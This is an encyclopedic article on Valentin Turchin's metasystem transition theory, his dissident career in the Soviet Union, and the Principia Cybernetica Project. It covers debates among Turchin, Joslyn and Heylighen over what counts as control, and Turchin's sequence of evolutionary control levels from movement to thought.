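# Metasystem Transition Theory and the Principia Cybernetica Project

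## Valentin Turchin and Soviet cybernetics

Metasystem transition theory is an account of evolution by Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), a Soviet physicist, computer scientist and dissident. Turchin held that living things, minds and societies grow more complex in steps, and that at each step many similar systems come under a new level of control. He called such a step a metasystem transition. He used the idea to explain how nervous systems, language and science arose, applied it to computer programs, and predicted from it that people would one day join into larger beings. After emigrating to the United States, he founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with Cliff Joslyn, an American systems theorist. Francis Heylighen, a physicist and systems theorist in Brussels, joined them soon afterwards. The three set out to build a complete philosophy on Turchin's idea, with many authors working together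 over computer networks.

### Feedback and control

Turchin took his vocabulary from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) defined cybernetics more broadly, as the science of "relationships, control, and organization in all types of objects".

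A room thermostat illustrates feedback and control. A thermostat set to 20 °C measures the air temperature, compares the reading with the setting, and switches the heater on if the air is too cold. The heater warms the air, which changes the next reading, and the thermostat switches the heater off once the air is warm enough. Feedback is this return of an action's result to the device that acted. Control means that one system constrains what another does in order to reach or keep a preferred state. Here the thermostat controls the heater, and the preferred state is a room at 20 °C.

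If the person in the room feels chilly and turns the dial to 22, she changes the setting by which the thermostat governs the heater. She is controlling a controller, so she, the thermostat and the heater form a control hierarchy, a stack of levels in which each level controls the activity of the one below. If the owner of an office block puts forty such thermostats under one central program, the program adds a new level of control above many similar systems, which is roughly the kind of event Turchin had in mind.

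Turchin illustrated the idea of an internal representation with an animal that "loves" water at 16 °C. The firing rate of certain nerve cells represents that temperature, and the animal swims about until its surroundings match. Turchin's Russian word for this representation was *predstavlenie*, which he also used for human mental images. He first preferred to translate it as "notion", but that sounded odd when applied to an amoeba, and the translator settled on "representation". The historian of science Loren Graham, who wrote the book's foreword, considered the use of one word for both fish and people an unresolved philosophical problem as well as a linguistic one, because the theory also claimed that people had qualitatively new properties.

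### Cybernetics under Stalin and after

Soviet ideologists at first treated cybernetics as an enemy doctrine. Press attacks began in 1950, and a 1954 philosophical dictionary defined the field as a reactionary pseudoscience from America. Engineers nevertheless kept building the state's first large computers. According to Nautilus, computer specialists supported the campaign only in words, while two top-secret programmes produced machines for military calculation. One of these, the Strela, was used to help design the hydrogen bomb.

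Official opinion turned in favour of cybernetics after Stalin's death in 1953. The leading Soviet philosophy journal printed two defences of it in 1955, Russian translations of Wiener followed in 1958, and in 1961 a Communist Party congress named it among the major tools for creating a communist society. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how cybernetics went from a supposed weapon of imperialism to a movement for radical reform of Stalinist science, then to an official favourite, and by the end of the 1960s to a shallow fashion. In the reforming years, its supporters valued it for its objectivity and used it to challenge the existing order in politics, economics and science.

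Turchin came to computing in 1964, when Soviet cybernetics was near its peak, and wrote his main book after its decline had begun. His preface still has the tone of the earlier fight over cybernetics. He complained that some philosophers saw the field as an infringement on their territory, and he expected it to take over much of the theory of knowledge, as physics and astronomy had once taken over natural philosophy. This was a bold thing to write in a state whose official doctrine was a philosophy, even if, as Graham insisted, Turchin did not intend the book as a political statement.

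### Physicist, programmer, dissident

Turchin was born on 14 February 1931 in Podolsk, near Moscow, and graduated from Moscow University in theoretical physics in 1952. He then worked on slow neutrons and solid-state physics at the Physics and Energetics Institute in the science town of Obninsk. *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin* (1990), on Principia Cybernetica Web, dates his degrees to 1952, 1957 and 1963, whereas *Turchin Valentin Fedorovich*, on the Russian mathematics database Math-Net.Ru, dates his doctorate to 1957. Soviet science had two postgraduate degrees, candidate and doctor, so he probably received the first in 1957 and the second in 1963.

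In 1964 Turchin moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. There he worked on statistical methods and created Refal, a programming language based on matching patterns of symbols. Refal became widely used in the Soviet Union. By 1977 he had published more than 65 works in his field, and Graham ranked him among the country's leading computer specialists of the 1960s and early 1970s.

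Turchin's political difficulties began in 1968, when he and hundreds of other scientists and intellectuals signed letters against the crackdown on dissidents that came before and during the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. That year he also wrote an essay, "The Inertia of Fear", which circulated underground as a typed manuscript (samizdat). In 1970 he joined the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the historian Roy Medvedev in an open letter on the need for democratisation.

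Turchin faced heavier penalties after September 1973, when he was one of the few people in the country to publicly defend Sakharov against attacks in the Soviet press. By then he headed a laboratory at an institute that designed automated systems for the construction industry. His colleagues denounced him, and the institute demoted him to senior research associate and then, in July 1974, dismissed him. Other employers would not hire him. On 9 July Sakharov appealed to the scientists of the world on his behalf, writing that the authorities had condemned Turchin to "unemployment and privations" for the statement of September 1973. The text is in *Letters and Statements, December 1974*, in A Chronicle of Current Events, the underground bulletin of the Soviet human rights movement. For the next few years Turchin's wife, a mathematician, supported him and their two sons.

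According to the Principia Cybernetica Web notes, Turchin lost his laboratory after the 1968 essay began to circulate, but Graham's dating looks more reliable because he was writing in June 1977, much closer to the events. He describes Turchin's post at the Institute of Applied Mathematics as that of a senior researcher, with no laboratory. In his appeal, Sakharov also traces the punishment to 1973.

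Turchin was one of several founders of the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International, though he is commonly said to have founded it himself, and he later became its chairman. According to the historian Benjamin Nathans in *Soviet human rights activists to Amnesty International*, the physicist Andrei Tverdokhlebov and several others formed Group-73 in September 1973, on the model of Amnesty's local groups. Turchin and six more people joined them in formally applying to Amnesty on 6 October. The application split the London leadership. Seán MacBride, who chaired Amnesty's executive committee, was cultivating a dialogue with Soviet officials and feared that recognizing the dissidents would end it. He resigned in September 1974, and the committee then admitted the Moscow group. Nathans places Turchin's dismissal from his job in the months after this recognition, but Sakharov's appeal shows that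 Turchin was already out of work in July.

Amnesty did not allow its local groups to take up the cases of prisoners in their own country, so the Moscow group appealed for people held in Spain, Sri Lanka and Uruguay. Its members also wrote to Amnesty's international council that methods like Amnesty's were the only way to a "genuine integration of free people", within one state or across the planet. It is unclear who drafted the letter, but the phrase closely resembles Turchin's theory, in which the free integration of individuals is the next task of social evolution.

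The KGB soon arrested Tverdokhlebov and another member, the biologist Sergei Kovalev, and on 18 April 1975, as A Chronicle of Current Events reported, searched the homes of Turchin and two others in the group. American universities had invited Turchin to teach in 1974 and 1975, but the government refused him an exit visa. *Those Who Have Left, November 1977*, in A Chronicle of Current Events, describes how he received one in the autumn of 1977. On 4 October investigators summoned him for questioning about Alexander Ginzburg, Sakharov's arrested secretary, and asked who had given Ginzburg the idea of working for Sakharov. Turchin refused to answer. They sent him straight to the visa office, where officials gave him an exit visa valid until 15 October, and he left on the 14th. Some later accounts call this an expulsion, while Nathans writes that he accepted the KGB's offer of emigration. The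 difference was small, since he had eleven days to pack and faced a serious risk of prison if he stayed.

In New York he worked first at the Courant Institute, a centre for mathematics and computing, and from 1979 at City College, where he was professor of computer science until he retired in 1999. He died in Oakland, New Jersey, on 7 April 2010. His son Peter Turchin is known for mathematical models of history. Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, is a different person.

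### Two books and their dates

Turchin wrote *The Phenomenon of Science* in 1970, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web notes. Graham says Turchin wrote it before his personal difficulties began. This fits the 1970 date only if "difficulties" means the sanctions of 1973 and after, because Graham dates the first political trouble to 1968. A leading Soviet publishing house accepted the manuscript after preliminary reviewers praised it, and stopped publication only after Turchin had been criticized on other grounds. Columbia University Press published Brand Frentz's English translation in New York in 1977, and a Russian edition appeared in Moscow in 2000.

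*The Inertia of Fear* began as a samizdat article in 1968, which Turchin later expanded into a book. *Samizdat Update, December 1975*, in A Chronicle of Current Events, describes the book's first part, "Totalitarianism", as already in circulation. Its foreword presented Turchin as a socialist, though not a Marxist, who supported gradual democratic change. Khronika Press in New York published the whole work in Russian in 1977, and Columbia published the English edition, *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview*, in 1981. Josephson's (1983) review of the English edition names Guy Daniels as the translator.

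In a joint review of *The Phenomenon of Science* and its companion, Joslyn (1986) gave the companion's 1968 text the long title of the 1981 English version, and others have repeated this. He added that the English version was revised, with an expanded cybernetic theory of society. The 1981 book is therefore poor evidence of what Turchin thought in 1968.

The Principia Cybernetica notes present *The Phenomenon of Science* as a broader and deeper version of the earlier political work, but Turchin describes a different origin for the metasystem transition in his preface. He writes that he first used the idea to analyse the sign systems of science, meaning its languages and notations, and only then found that he could describe the whole evolution of life in the same way.

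### Graham on Turchin's predecessors

Graham warned readers that the book would remind them of other writers, and he named eleven, including Wiener, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Vladimir Vernadsky and Alexander Bogdanov. Teilhard, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, saw evolution as a movement towards a shared planetary mind; Turchin's title probably echoes his *The Phenomenon of Man*. Vernadsky, a Russian geochemist, treated life and then human thought as forces that reshape the planet. Bogdanov, a physician and early Bolshevik, proposed a universal science of organisation decades before cybernetics. Graham judged that Turchin borrowed selectively from such writers and agreed fully with none of them.

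Graham contrasted Turchin with his predecessors, many of whom gave a place to God or to a special life force. Turchin rejected both, and in his scheme evolution has no goals, only random variation and selection. Other predecessors explained everything by the mechanics of the parts, which left no room for the new levels of organisation on which Turchin's account depends. Graham thought Turchin's version also differed from all of theirs in relying heavily on cybernetics and in treating scientific concepts as things that evolve under the same regularities as molecules and animals. Graham expected this treatment of scientific concepts to draw objections, and knew of no other author who had worked science so thoroughly into a history of nature.

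He also credited Turchin with the advantage of writing later, since all the predecessors except Wiener had written too early to use information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty. Joslyn, an admirer, found that Turchin had hardly used it. The book does not refer to information theory, never mentions entropy (the theory's measure of uncertainty) and discusses information only in passing. Joslyn was also unhappy with sentences that give nature a "next task", because evolution has no goals. He hoped that the translation and popular style were to blame. Both complaints weaken Graham's view of the book as a more rigorous successor to the older cosmic schemes. Its cybernetics consists of concepts and examples, with very little mathematics.

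Turchin also drew on Hegel, the German philosopher who influenced Marx and an awkward source for a dissident. Turchin argued that classical logic describes the attributes of things but not their relations, and he took from Hegel the principle that a change in quantity can become a change in quality. Graham traced this to Turchin's Soviet education in philosophy. Graham would not call the theory Marxist on that account, since many non-Marxists also believe in distinct levels of natural law, and he thought most Marxists would reject at least the idea of a super-being made of integrated people. Even that idea had a half-hidden Soviet precedent in "God-building", the attempt of some early Bolsheviks to make a religion out of collective humanity.

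## What a metasystem transition is

Turchin's definition of a metasystem transition, which he and Joslyn give in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, starts with a system S of any kind that can be copied, possibly with variations. The copies come together in a new system, S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production. S′ is a metasystem with respect to S, and the creation of S′ is a metasystem transition. If several systems like S′ later come under a controller of their own, a third level appears, and repeated transitions build a control hierarchy.

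Turchin (1995), in *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition*, a conversation between himself and an imaginary sceptic, also put the definition into symbols, with C′ for the controller:

S → S′ = C′ * (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

The signs are not arithmetic. The plus signs list the systems that join, and the star places them under C′.

Turchin called the original system S the scope of the transition and the number n its scale. For the forty office thermostats under one central program, the scope is a thermostat and the scale is forty. The scale can be as low as one, in which case nothing is copied but a new level of control still appears, as when a person starts to adjust the dial of a single thermostat. Allowing a scale of one removes much of the definition, since copying and joining were two of its conditions. Turchin was also inconsistent about whether integration is required. Early in the dialogue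 he writes that integration "usually" accompanies a new level of control, but later he calls integration a necessary condition.

The scope of a metasystem transition can be a small part of a larger system. A transition inside an animal's brain leaves the animal a single organism, and an army integrates individual conscripts, not whole societies. In *From Step to Step*, the fifth chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin pointed out that a transition may happen in a subsystem of a subsystem. It may then greatly improve that part while making little difference to the whole.

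Turchin had a second way of describing a transition, by what the new level does. If A is the activity of the highest level before the transition, and A′ is the activity of the level that appears above it, then

control of A = A′

A single cell that swims at random has the activity of movement. If its surroundings come to determine when and where it swims, it has gained irritability, a simple response to a stimulus. Turchin writes this as "control of movement = irritability", where the equals sign names the new activity. The formula let him trace the evolution of behaviour without knowing how the nervous systems involved were built.

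It misses some cases, however, including the multicellular organism, which Turchin and Joslyn call a classic case. In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, the third chapter of the 1977 book, Turchin wrote that the joining of cells was a transition only in structure and could not be described in functional terms. Single cells could already respond to stimuli, so the first many-celled bodies introduced no new type of activity.

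Neither description explains where the controller comes from. The sceptic in the dialogue finds something mystical about its origin, and Turchin replies that there is apparently no general mechanism, only some common patterns. One is a collective effect. Two or three atoms in the right arrangement do not make a crystal, but above a certain number the arrangement becomes stable and grows. Another is an unstable balance of power. An animal slightly stronger than the rest takes more food and becomes stronger still, and the first person in a group to own a gun can stop the others from getting guns. Turchin thought that hierarchies in human societies arose this way. Such a controller need not benefit the group, which fits poorly with his view that transitions occur in biological evolution because they improve survival.

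### Branching growth of the penultimate level

After a transition, the controller is at the top, or ultimate, level, and the systems it controls are at the penultimate level. In 1977 Turchin argued that the controller begins to form while there are still few copies of the controlled system, and that the copies multiply afterwards because the controller makes it useful to have more of them. He called this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level.

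Turchin argued that the transition has to start with a few units because the number of possible arrangements grows so quickly. Five units can be lined up in 5! = 120 different orders, and trial and error can test them all. A hundred units have 100! orders, a number with 158 digits, and Turchin judged that evolution would not find a useful one among them in ten billion years. Evolution therefore has to find an arrangement of a few units that works. Once it has a controller for these, the same controller can often manage many more. Larger wholes also have advantages, since the energy that holds a body together grows with its volume, while disturbances from outside grow only with its surface.

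An animal's eyes show how the two levels might reinforce each other. One light-sensitive cell can steer an animal towards or away from light. A hundred such cells supply more information than the animal can use, unless a further level condenses their signals into something it can act on. Once that level exists, extra receptors become useful, and having more receptors makes it useful to improve the controller. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* describes this as positive feedback, in which a small change accelerates sharply and then slows as the system approaches a new equilibrium.

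Turchin's main examples come from early life. Once sequences of four kinds of nucleotide, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, coded for proteins, the chains lengthened to many thousands of units. Once cells could cooperate, bodies grew from a few cells to the size of present-day animals. The second example fits the law better because animals have nervous and hormonal systems that plainly control other cells. Turchin says a "principle of coding" controls the nucleotides, but such a principle is not obviously a controller. He also wrote only that such growth is typical, and gave no rate or number that would show the law had failed.

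### Two senses of control

The definition depends on what counts as control. Turchin called what a thermostat does regulation, and he thought cyberneticians were wrong to equate this with control in general. He wanted control to include duplication, variation, integration, manipulation and exploration too. One of his reasons came from science, where he regarded the creation of formal logic, an artificial language in which mathematicians can study proofs as objects, as a typical metasystem transition, even though formal logic does not hold any variable steady.

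Turchin defined the wider sense in terms of action and freedom. An agent performs actions, and it is free if more than one action is open to it. A controller restricts the freedom of another system. It can act on that system in any way, even by destroying it, but the controlled system can act back only by changing the controller's representation of it, as the air in a room affects a thermostat only through the thermometer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control* (1996), by the project's three editors and their colleague Johan Bollen, added a goal, with which the controller compares its representation. It allowed that any of these components could be missing in "degenerate" cases, and admitted that most other writers would not call some of these cases control. Turchin's extreme example was cosmic rays, which in his view control genes by causing mutations, with no representation of the genes.

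Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, worried about this breadth and separated two senses of "control". In the weak sense, which he called control₁, one system controls another if its actions restrict the other's freedom in any way. A ball that rolls into a valley and comes to rest is controlled in this sense, because the slope and friction determine where it stops. Joslyn objected that every stable thing in the universe would then count as controlled, and the word would no longer distinguish anything.

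In the strong sense, control₂, the controlled quantity stays steady despite disturbances that would otherwise move it. The ball would have to stay at one point on the valley wall even as the valley changed shape. A thermostat and heater keep a room's temperature steady in this way. A spinning top is active and stable, but it does not have control₂ because it shifts when someone tilts the table.

Joslyn illustrated strong control with an imaginary organism that lives where warm surface water meets colder water below. It can be too hot, too cold or just right, and it can go up, go down or do nothing. There are 3³ = 27 possible rules that assign one of these actions to each state. Only three keep it at the right temperature. Under all three, it goes down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold, and they differ only in what it does when the temperature is right. Narrowing 27 rules to 3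 takes log₂(27/3), or about 3.17, bits of information. The laws of physics don't determine this selection. It results from natural selection in an organism and from an engineer's choice in a machine, so Joslyn concluded that strong control occurs only in living things and in what they build.

This conclusion conflicts directly with Turchin's favourite example from physics. When two hydrogen atoms form a molecule, Turchin held, a metasystem transition occurs, because the shared electron shell now controls the two protons. If something pushes a proton so that the distance x between the atoms departs from its equilibrium value x₀, a force F = −k(x − x₀) drives it back. Turchin called this a clear case of regulation. Put together with Newton's second law, his equations give

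m d²x/dt² = −k(x − x₀)

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. Joslyn used the spring to illustrate weak control, and wrote that a system with nothing more than such an equilibrium does not have control in the strong sense. Both papers appeared in 1995 in the same issue of the journal *World Futures*, so two founders of the project were using the same piece of mechanics to make opposite points. Joslyn asked outright which sense a metasystem transition requires. He leaned towards the strong one, because it would give the theory a richer account of hierarchies, but he left the matter for later work.

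### The freedom of the parts and of the whole

A controller restricts its subsystems, but the project's editors claim in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metaphysics* that a metasystem transition increases the system's overall freedom and adaptivity while producing a higher level of control. Joslyn (1992), in *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition*, had written only that the freedom of the whole *may* increase. He thought of freedom as divided between the parts and the whole. At one extreme, the molecules in a sealed container of gas move as randomly as they can, while the pressure and temperature of the whole do not change. At the other, the parts of a machine can move only along fixed paths.

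The stronger claim, that the whole gains freedom, is hard to assess without a measure of freedom, and the simplest measure counts against it. In his 1995 paper, Joslyn defined freedom as the presence of variety, meaning that a thing can be in more than one distinct state. Two light switches have four joint settings. A rule that the switches must match leaves two, and no rule over a fixed set of switches can add a fifth. If the whole gains freedom, it must be because it can do new kinds of things, as muscle cells that contract together can move a limb.

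Turchin gave a better argument in his dialogue, where he wrote that an action can increase freedom only by restricting a restriction. Releasing a prisoner, for example, restricts the power of the locks and jailers to hold him. By the same reasoning, a nervous system restricts an animal's cells but frees the animal from some of the limits set by cold or hunger. That seems right for animals, but a new controller need not have this effect, because a mechanism could meet Turchin's definition while restricting only its subsystems.

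### Heylighen's alternative

In their overview of the Principia Cybernetica Project's *World Futures* special issue, "The Quantum of Evolution", Heylighen and Joslyn acknowledged that Heylighen's definition of a metasystem transition differed in some respects from Turchin's. Heylighen began with variety and defined a system as a constraint on it. The two matching switches form a system in this sense, since only two of their four settings can occur.

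He then distinguished variety, a static range of possibilities, from variation, which is change over time. A metasystem is a constrained variation of constrained variety. For example, an animal's inborn reflexes constrain its behaviour, because each stimulus leads to only one of many conceivable responses. If the animal can learn, its reflexes change, so the constraint varies. If it keeps only the changes that bring some reward, that variation is also constrained. Heylighen used constraint, variety and variation as the three dimensions of a 2 × 2 × 2 classification of higher-order systems. This classification separates two classes of metasystem from other products of emergence, such as the supersystem, which results from integration alone.

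Heylighen departs most from Turchin in not requiring a metasystem to have a controller. He treats control as a constraint exerted by a separate system, which is only one of the ways variation can be constrained. On Principia Cybernetica Web, for example, he considered a sexually reproducing species a metasystem, although no member or organ of it directs the mixing of genes. His reason was that a sexually reproducing organism never makes an exact copy of itself, and only the species, with its shared pool of genes, persists.

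In 1977 Turchin had called the metasystem transition the "universal quantum of development". Heylighen saw transitions as less abrupt, describing them as phases of faster change within a continuous growth of variety. He explained branching growth by arguing that an increase in either variety or constraint makes the other more useful.

Heylighen and Turchin also disagreed about human society. Heylighen thought social integration had produced only a supersystem, because it constrained the exchange of thoughts but not the development of new systems of thinking. Turchin replied that society turns individuals' thoughts into systems of thinking and implants these in the next generation, and that a person alone could not create our culture in a million years. This shows that culture depends on society, which Heylighen could accept, but not that society controls thinking in any sense stronger than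 constraint.

Heylighen directs the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition research group. The group's *evolution of complexity* page now applies "metasystem transition" to the emergence of any new level during evolution, with no mention of control.

### Simon, Powers and Campbell

Several American theorists had proposed evolutionary hierarchies that resemble Turchin's. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that complex systems evolve much faster when they are built from stable intermediate parts. A watchmaker who assembles a watch in modules loses little work when interrupted, while one who assembles it piece by piece has to start again. This is close to Turchin's combinatorial argument, but Simon's modules only have to hold together and don't need another part to control them.

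William Powers, an engineer who developed a control theory of behaviour, came closer to Turchin on control. In his account, an organism acts to keep its perceptions at reference values, and higher control loops set those values for lower ones. Turchin's dialogue similarly describes a higher level setting a goal for the level below, much as a computer program calls a subprogram. But Powers's levels all have perception, feedback and a reference value, so he was describing control in Joslyn's strong sense.

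The psychologist Donald Campbell described a nested hierarchy of "vicarious selectors", processes inside an organism that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal's sense of taste can make it spit out a bitter plant before the plant poisons it. Turchin's theory of thought is very similar, since he held that people test actions in imagination and discard the bad ones without performing them. He avoided Campbell's term "blind variation" because people often make informed guesses. Heylighen and Joslyn thought Turchin differed from Powers and Campbell mainly in his attention to how a new level arises, rather than to which levels exist.

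### Hard cases

An army of conscripts has commanders, orders and reports, and it can hold a position against attack, so it has control even in the strong sense. It fits the copying half of the definition less well. The controlling mechanism is supposed to control the production of the subsystems, but an army draws its recruits from an existing population, so it fits only if recruitment and training count as production. In *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, Sharov (1998) relaxed this half further by admitting "heterogeneous" transitions, in which dissimilar organisms unite by symbiosis, as well as "homogeneous" ones, which start from copies.

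Turchin also thought that a free market, together with state regulation and bank finance, controls industry. Markets do have feedback, since a shortage raises the price, which attracts supply. But after a bad harvest the price moves to a new level, as Joslyn's ball does when the valley changes shape, rather than returning to a set value. The market is also not a separate system with a representation of the traders and a goal for them. A central bank that adjusts interest rates to keep inflation near a target would be a much clearer example of a controller.

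Turchin changed how he classified crystallization. In 1977 he used the freezing of a liquid to illustrate the "stairway effect", in which one small step makes a whole series of further steps possible. He treated freezing as a quantitative process and contrasted it with the metasystem transition, which he considered qualitative. In 1995, when the sceptic asks whether crystallization is a metasystem transition, Turchin says that it is, with the atom as its scope and a scale of about 6 × 10²³ for a gram-atom of matter.

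In the same dialogue, Turchin denies that an ant colony is a new stage of evolution. He grants that one may justifiably call an anthill a single organism, but ants have no contact "by brains" and create no new models of reality. He therefore considers the colony a blind alley and cites ants as proof that integration is not enough for a metasystem transition. This is difficult to reconcile with his verdict on crystals. A colony responds to damage and shortage by changing what its workers do, which is more like control than anything that happens in a crystal. Both should count as transitions in the weak sense of control, and ants fit the strong sense far better than crystals do. Turchin seems to have excluded ants because their integration led to nothing further, but the definition does not require that it should.

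The earliest clumps of cells are the most serious problem for the definition, because multicellular life is the standard example of a metasystem transition. Turchin and Joslyn concede that control in these clumps consisted of "just holding cells together". The laws of nature did this, without any spatially separate structure, but the definition requires an additional mechanism that controls the subsystems. If adhesion is such a mechanism, so is whatever holds a pebble together. If it is not, the first clumps were not a metasystem, and the transition came later, when some cells began to regulate others.

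### Whether "control" keeps one meaning

Turchin replied that he had used a single general sense throughout. He told the sceptic that control is a limitation of freedom, which need not involve compulsion or harm. Someone who leads a lost person out of a maze by the hand is controlling him, and so is a mother who kisses her child. Hierarchy likewise meant only some order among lines of control, which can cross. In Turchin's example, a colonel commands a regiment, obeys his wife and, on holiday in Maine, is controlled by mosquitoes. When the sceptic suggested that another word might be better, Turchin answered that he could not find one.

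This refutes the charge that the theory favours coercion by definition, and it gives "control" one meaning, but that meaning is so broad that it covers almost any influence. Turchin wanted to show that the major steps in evolution are metasystem transitions. If every chemical bond also creates a level of control, that conclusion follows almost automatically, and it cannot explain why the origin of animals mattered more than water freezing. He did allow that controlling agents differ in strength, and he measured the strength of a physical one by its binding energy. But binding energy doesn't measure how well a system corrects for disturbances.

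Turchin's 1977 account provides a better defence. He writes that the rudiments of a controller form first, that the subsystems then multiply, and that in functional terms the transition becomes visible only after this growth. One could treat weak control as the usual beginning of a transition and strong control as its completion. The first sticky clumps of cells would then be a beginning, and the transition would be complete once the body could detect and correct disturbances among its cells. Adhesion would count as part of the transition without being equivalent to a nervous system. Critics could also check a claimed transition, because anyone who claims one must say which disturbances the new level corrects and how it detects them.

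On this account, crystals and hydrogen molecules no longer count as products of metasystem transitions, which means giving up Turchin's claim that these transitions are a fundamental feature of the world down to basic physics. Joslyn's analysis already pointed toward excluding them, but Turchin, writing in the same year, still included the molecules.

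## From movement to science in Turchin's sequence of control levels

Turchin's functional formula, control of A = A′, can be applied repeatedly because the new activity A′ may itself come under control. He used it to arrange the history of animals, people and societies in a single series, which Principia Cybernetica Web presents as six steps.

| Lower level | New level that controls it | Turchin's typical case |
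|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | Amoeba |
| Movement | Irritability (simple reflex) | Hydra |
| Irritability | Complex reflex | Ant |
| Reflexes | Associating | Dog |
| Associating | Thinking | Human being |
| Thinking | Culture | Human society |

### Movement, irritability and reflexes

Turchin's sequence begins with the question of why animals move, which he discussed in *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, the first chapter of his 1977 book. At a given level of light, a plant gains nothing by moving because its energy intake depends on the area of its leaves. A simple animal, however, absorbs food from the water around it, so even random movement brings it to fresh supplies. The parts of early cells had no fixed arrangement until membranes, cilia and flagella connected them and set them in motion. Turchin called this control of position.

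Movement becomes more useful if it depends on the surroundings. Turchin described a simple form of this in the hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. Its receptors, nerve cells that respond to outside stimuli, are linked directly to effectors, which make muscles contract. A hydra pricked with a needle squeezes itself into a ball. Such local links can produce fairly elaborate behaviour. If every point on a tentacle tightens the muscles beside it when touched, the tentacle will wrap itself around prey without any overall plan.

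As Turchin knew, irritability can occur without nerves. It also occurs in organisms that do not hunt for food. *The Evolution of Cognition* describes Euglena, a single-celled organism with an eyespot, which swims towards the light it needs for photosynthesis. Euglena fits the formula well, but it weakens Turchin's contrast between plants and animals because it gets energy from light and still benefits from moving.

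The complex reflex places further nerve cells between receptors and effectors, so that an effector can respond to a combination of stimuli. Turchin showed what this adds by counting possible behaviours. With two receptors and two effectors, each either active or at rest, there are 2² = 4 possible behaviours if each receptor has its own effector and the link either copies or reverses the signal. If each effector can depend on both receptors, it faces four situations and can respond to them in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so the pair has 16² = 256 possible behaviours. For n receptors and n effectors, the two numbers are 2ⁿ and 2^(n·2ⁿ). With n = 100, the second is about 10 to the power of 10³², so evolution could not have found a good network by trying every possibility.

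Turchin argued in the second chapter, *Hierarchical Structures*, that the solution is to build in layers, using copies of a few successfully connected cells as the units of the next layer. He illustrated this with a device that recognizes drawings of houses. Its screen has a million light-sensitive points, each supplying one bit. The first layer describes the picture as line segments, which takes 16,000 bits, and the second describes it as triangles, rectangles and parallelograms, which takes 5,830. A house is then a particular arrangement of four such shapes.

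His evidence that real nervous systems work this way came from frogs. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recorded signals in the frog's optic nerve and found four kinds of cell, which responded to lasting contrast, small convex objects, moving edges and sudden darkening. The frog's eye therefore sorts the image before the brain receives it. This supports the idea of layers, though it does not show that each layer evolved after the one below.

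### Representations and models

A complex reflex can also serve a goal, as in Turchin's example of a sea animal that "loves" water at 16 °C. The animal has a temperature receptor and a nerve cell, A, whose firing rate follows the temperature of the water. A second cell, Z, is a copy of A that is not connected to the receptor and always fires at the rate A reaches at 16 °C. An effector changes the volume of the animal's shell according to the difference between the two rates, so the animal rises towards the warmer surface when the water is too cold and sinks when it is too warm.

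The steady firing of Z represents a state of the world, water at 16 °C, that need not exist around the animal at the time. Here the representation serves as a goal. Turchin explained memory by proposing that other disconnected copies could store past situations. He invented the animal to show that copying and selection could produce such a circuit, and he admitted that science knew "virtually nothing" about how the brains of higher animals were organized for control.

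An animal whose reflexes are fixed at birth will repeat the same mistakes all its life. At the next level, which Turchin called associating, experience changes the connections between what an animal perceives and what it does. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, for example, a dog that has repeatedly heard a whistle at feeding time comes to salivate at the whistle alone. Turchin also included learning skills. A wolf cub chases fleeing animals by instinct but has to learn how to catch them. He thought that as animals evolved, their instincts became more abstract and left more of the detail to learning.

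A dog that has learned what usually follows what can also anticipate. It catches a lump of sugar by moving to where the sugar is about to be. Turchin concluded that the dog has a model of its surroundings, and in *Epistemology*, the opening part of his 1995 dialogue, he defined a model by the equation

F_a(M(W₁)) = M(W₂)

W₁ is the state of the world before an action a, and W₂ is the state afterwards. M is the procedure, such as perception, that turns a state of the world into a representation. F_a is an operation inside the model that imitates the effect of the action. The equation holds if applying F_a to the representation of W₁ gives the same result as performing the action and then observing the world.

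Suppose a cleverer relative of the 16-degree animal has a nerve cell that fires two impulses a second for every degree, and the water warms by one degree with each metre of ascent. At 14 °C, M(W₁) is 28. For the action "rise one metre", F_a adds 2, so the model predicts 30. The animal rises into water at 15 °C, the cell fires at M(W₂) = 30, and the prediction is correct. If the animal had met a cold current at 13 °C, the rate would have been 26 and the model would have been wrong. Turchin's original animal has no F_a, so it can correct a deviation from 16 °C but cannot predict what a movement will do.

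Waiting also counts as an action, so a model may run alongside the thing it represents. In one of Turchin's examples, besiegers place gunpowder under a fortress wall and light a candle that will ignite the powder when the candle burns down. Their leader lights an identical candle in his tent to judge how much time is left. The second candle needs no signals from the first, unlike a television picture of a football match, which corresponds to the match only because signals keep arriving from the stadium. A model that ran faster than the original would let its owner foresee the future.

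The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik thought of the brain this way before Turchin did, suggesting in 1943 that it contains small-scale models of reality. This part of the theory has held up well. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) start from the basic biological premise that the brain is predictive in their account of why people feel they should meet others' expectations.

### Thinking as control of associating

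Turchin introduced the step to human thought as a hypothesis, because so little was known about the brain. He argued that an animal associates two things only if they occur together in its experience, while a person can also connect things that have never occurred together, such as an elder tree in the garden and an uncle in Kiev. Most of these connections are useless, but someone who needs to drive a nail and has no hammer may look at a bronze bust of Napoleon and imagine using that instead.

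Turchin described imagination as a search. Suppose someone is in situation A, wants to reach Z, and knows which situations lead directly to which others. A leads to B, C and D. B leads only to E and F, which are dead ends. D leads to four more situations, one of which, I, leads to Z.

No single step leads from A to Z. Turchin's animal has only these associations, so it either does nothing or tries actions in no particular order. A person imagines having reached B, sees that only E and F follow, goes back and tries D, and eventually finds A → D → I → Z without moving. The person has added associations that the environment did not supply. Turchin's dog is similarly limited to what it has learned. It knows how to drag a bench and how to jump a fence from a bench already in place, but it will not combine the two to reach food on the other side unless someone trains it to.

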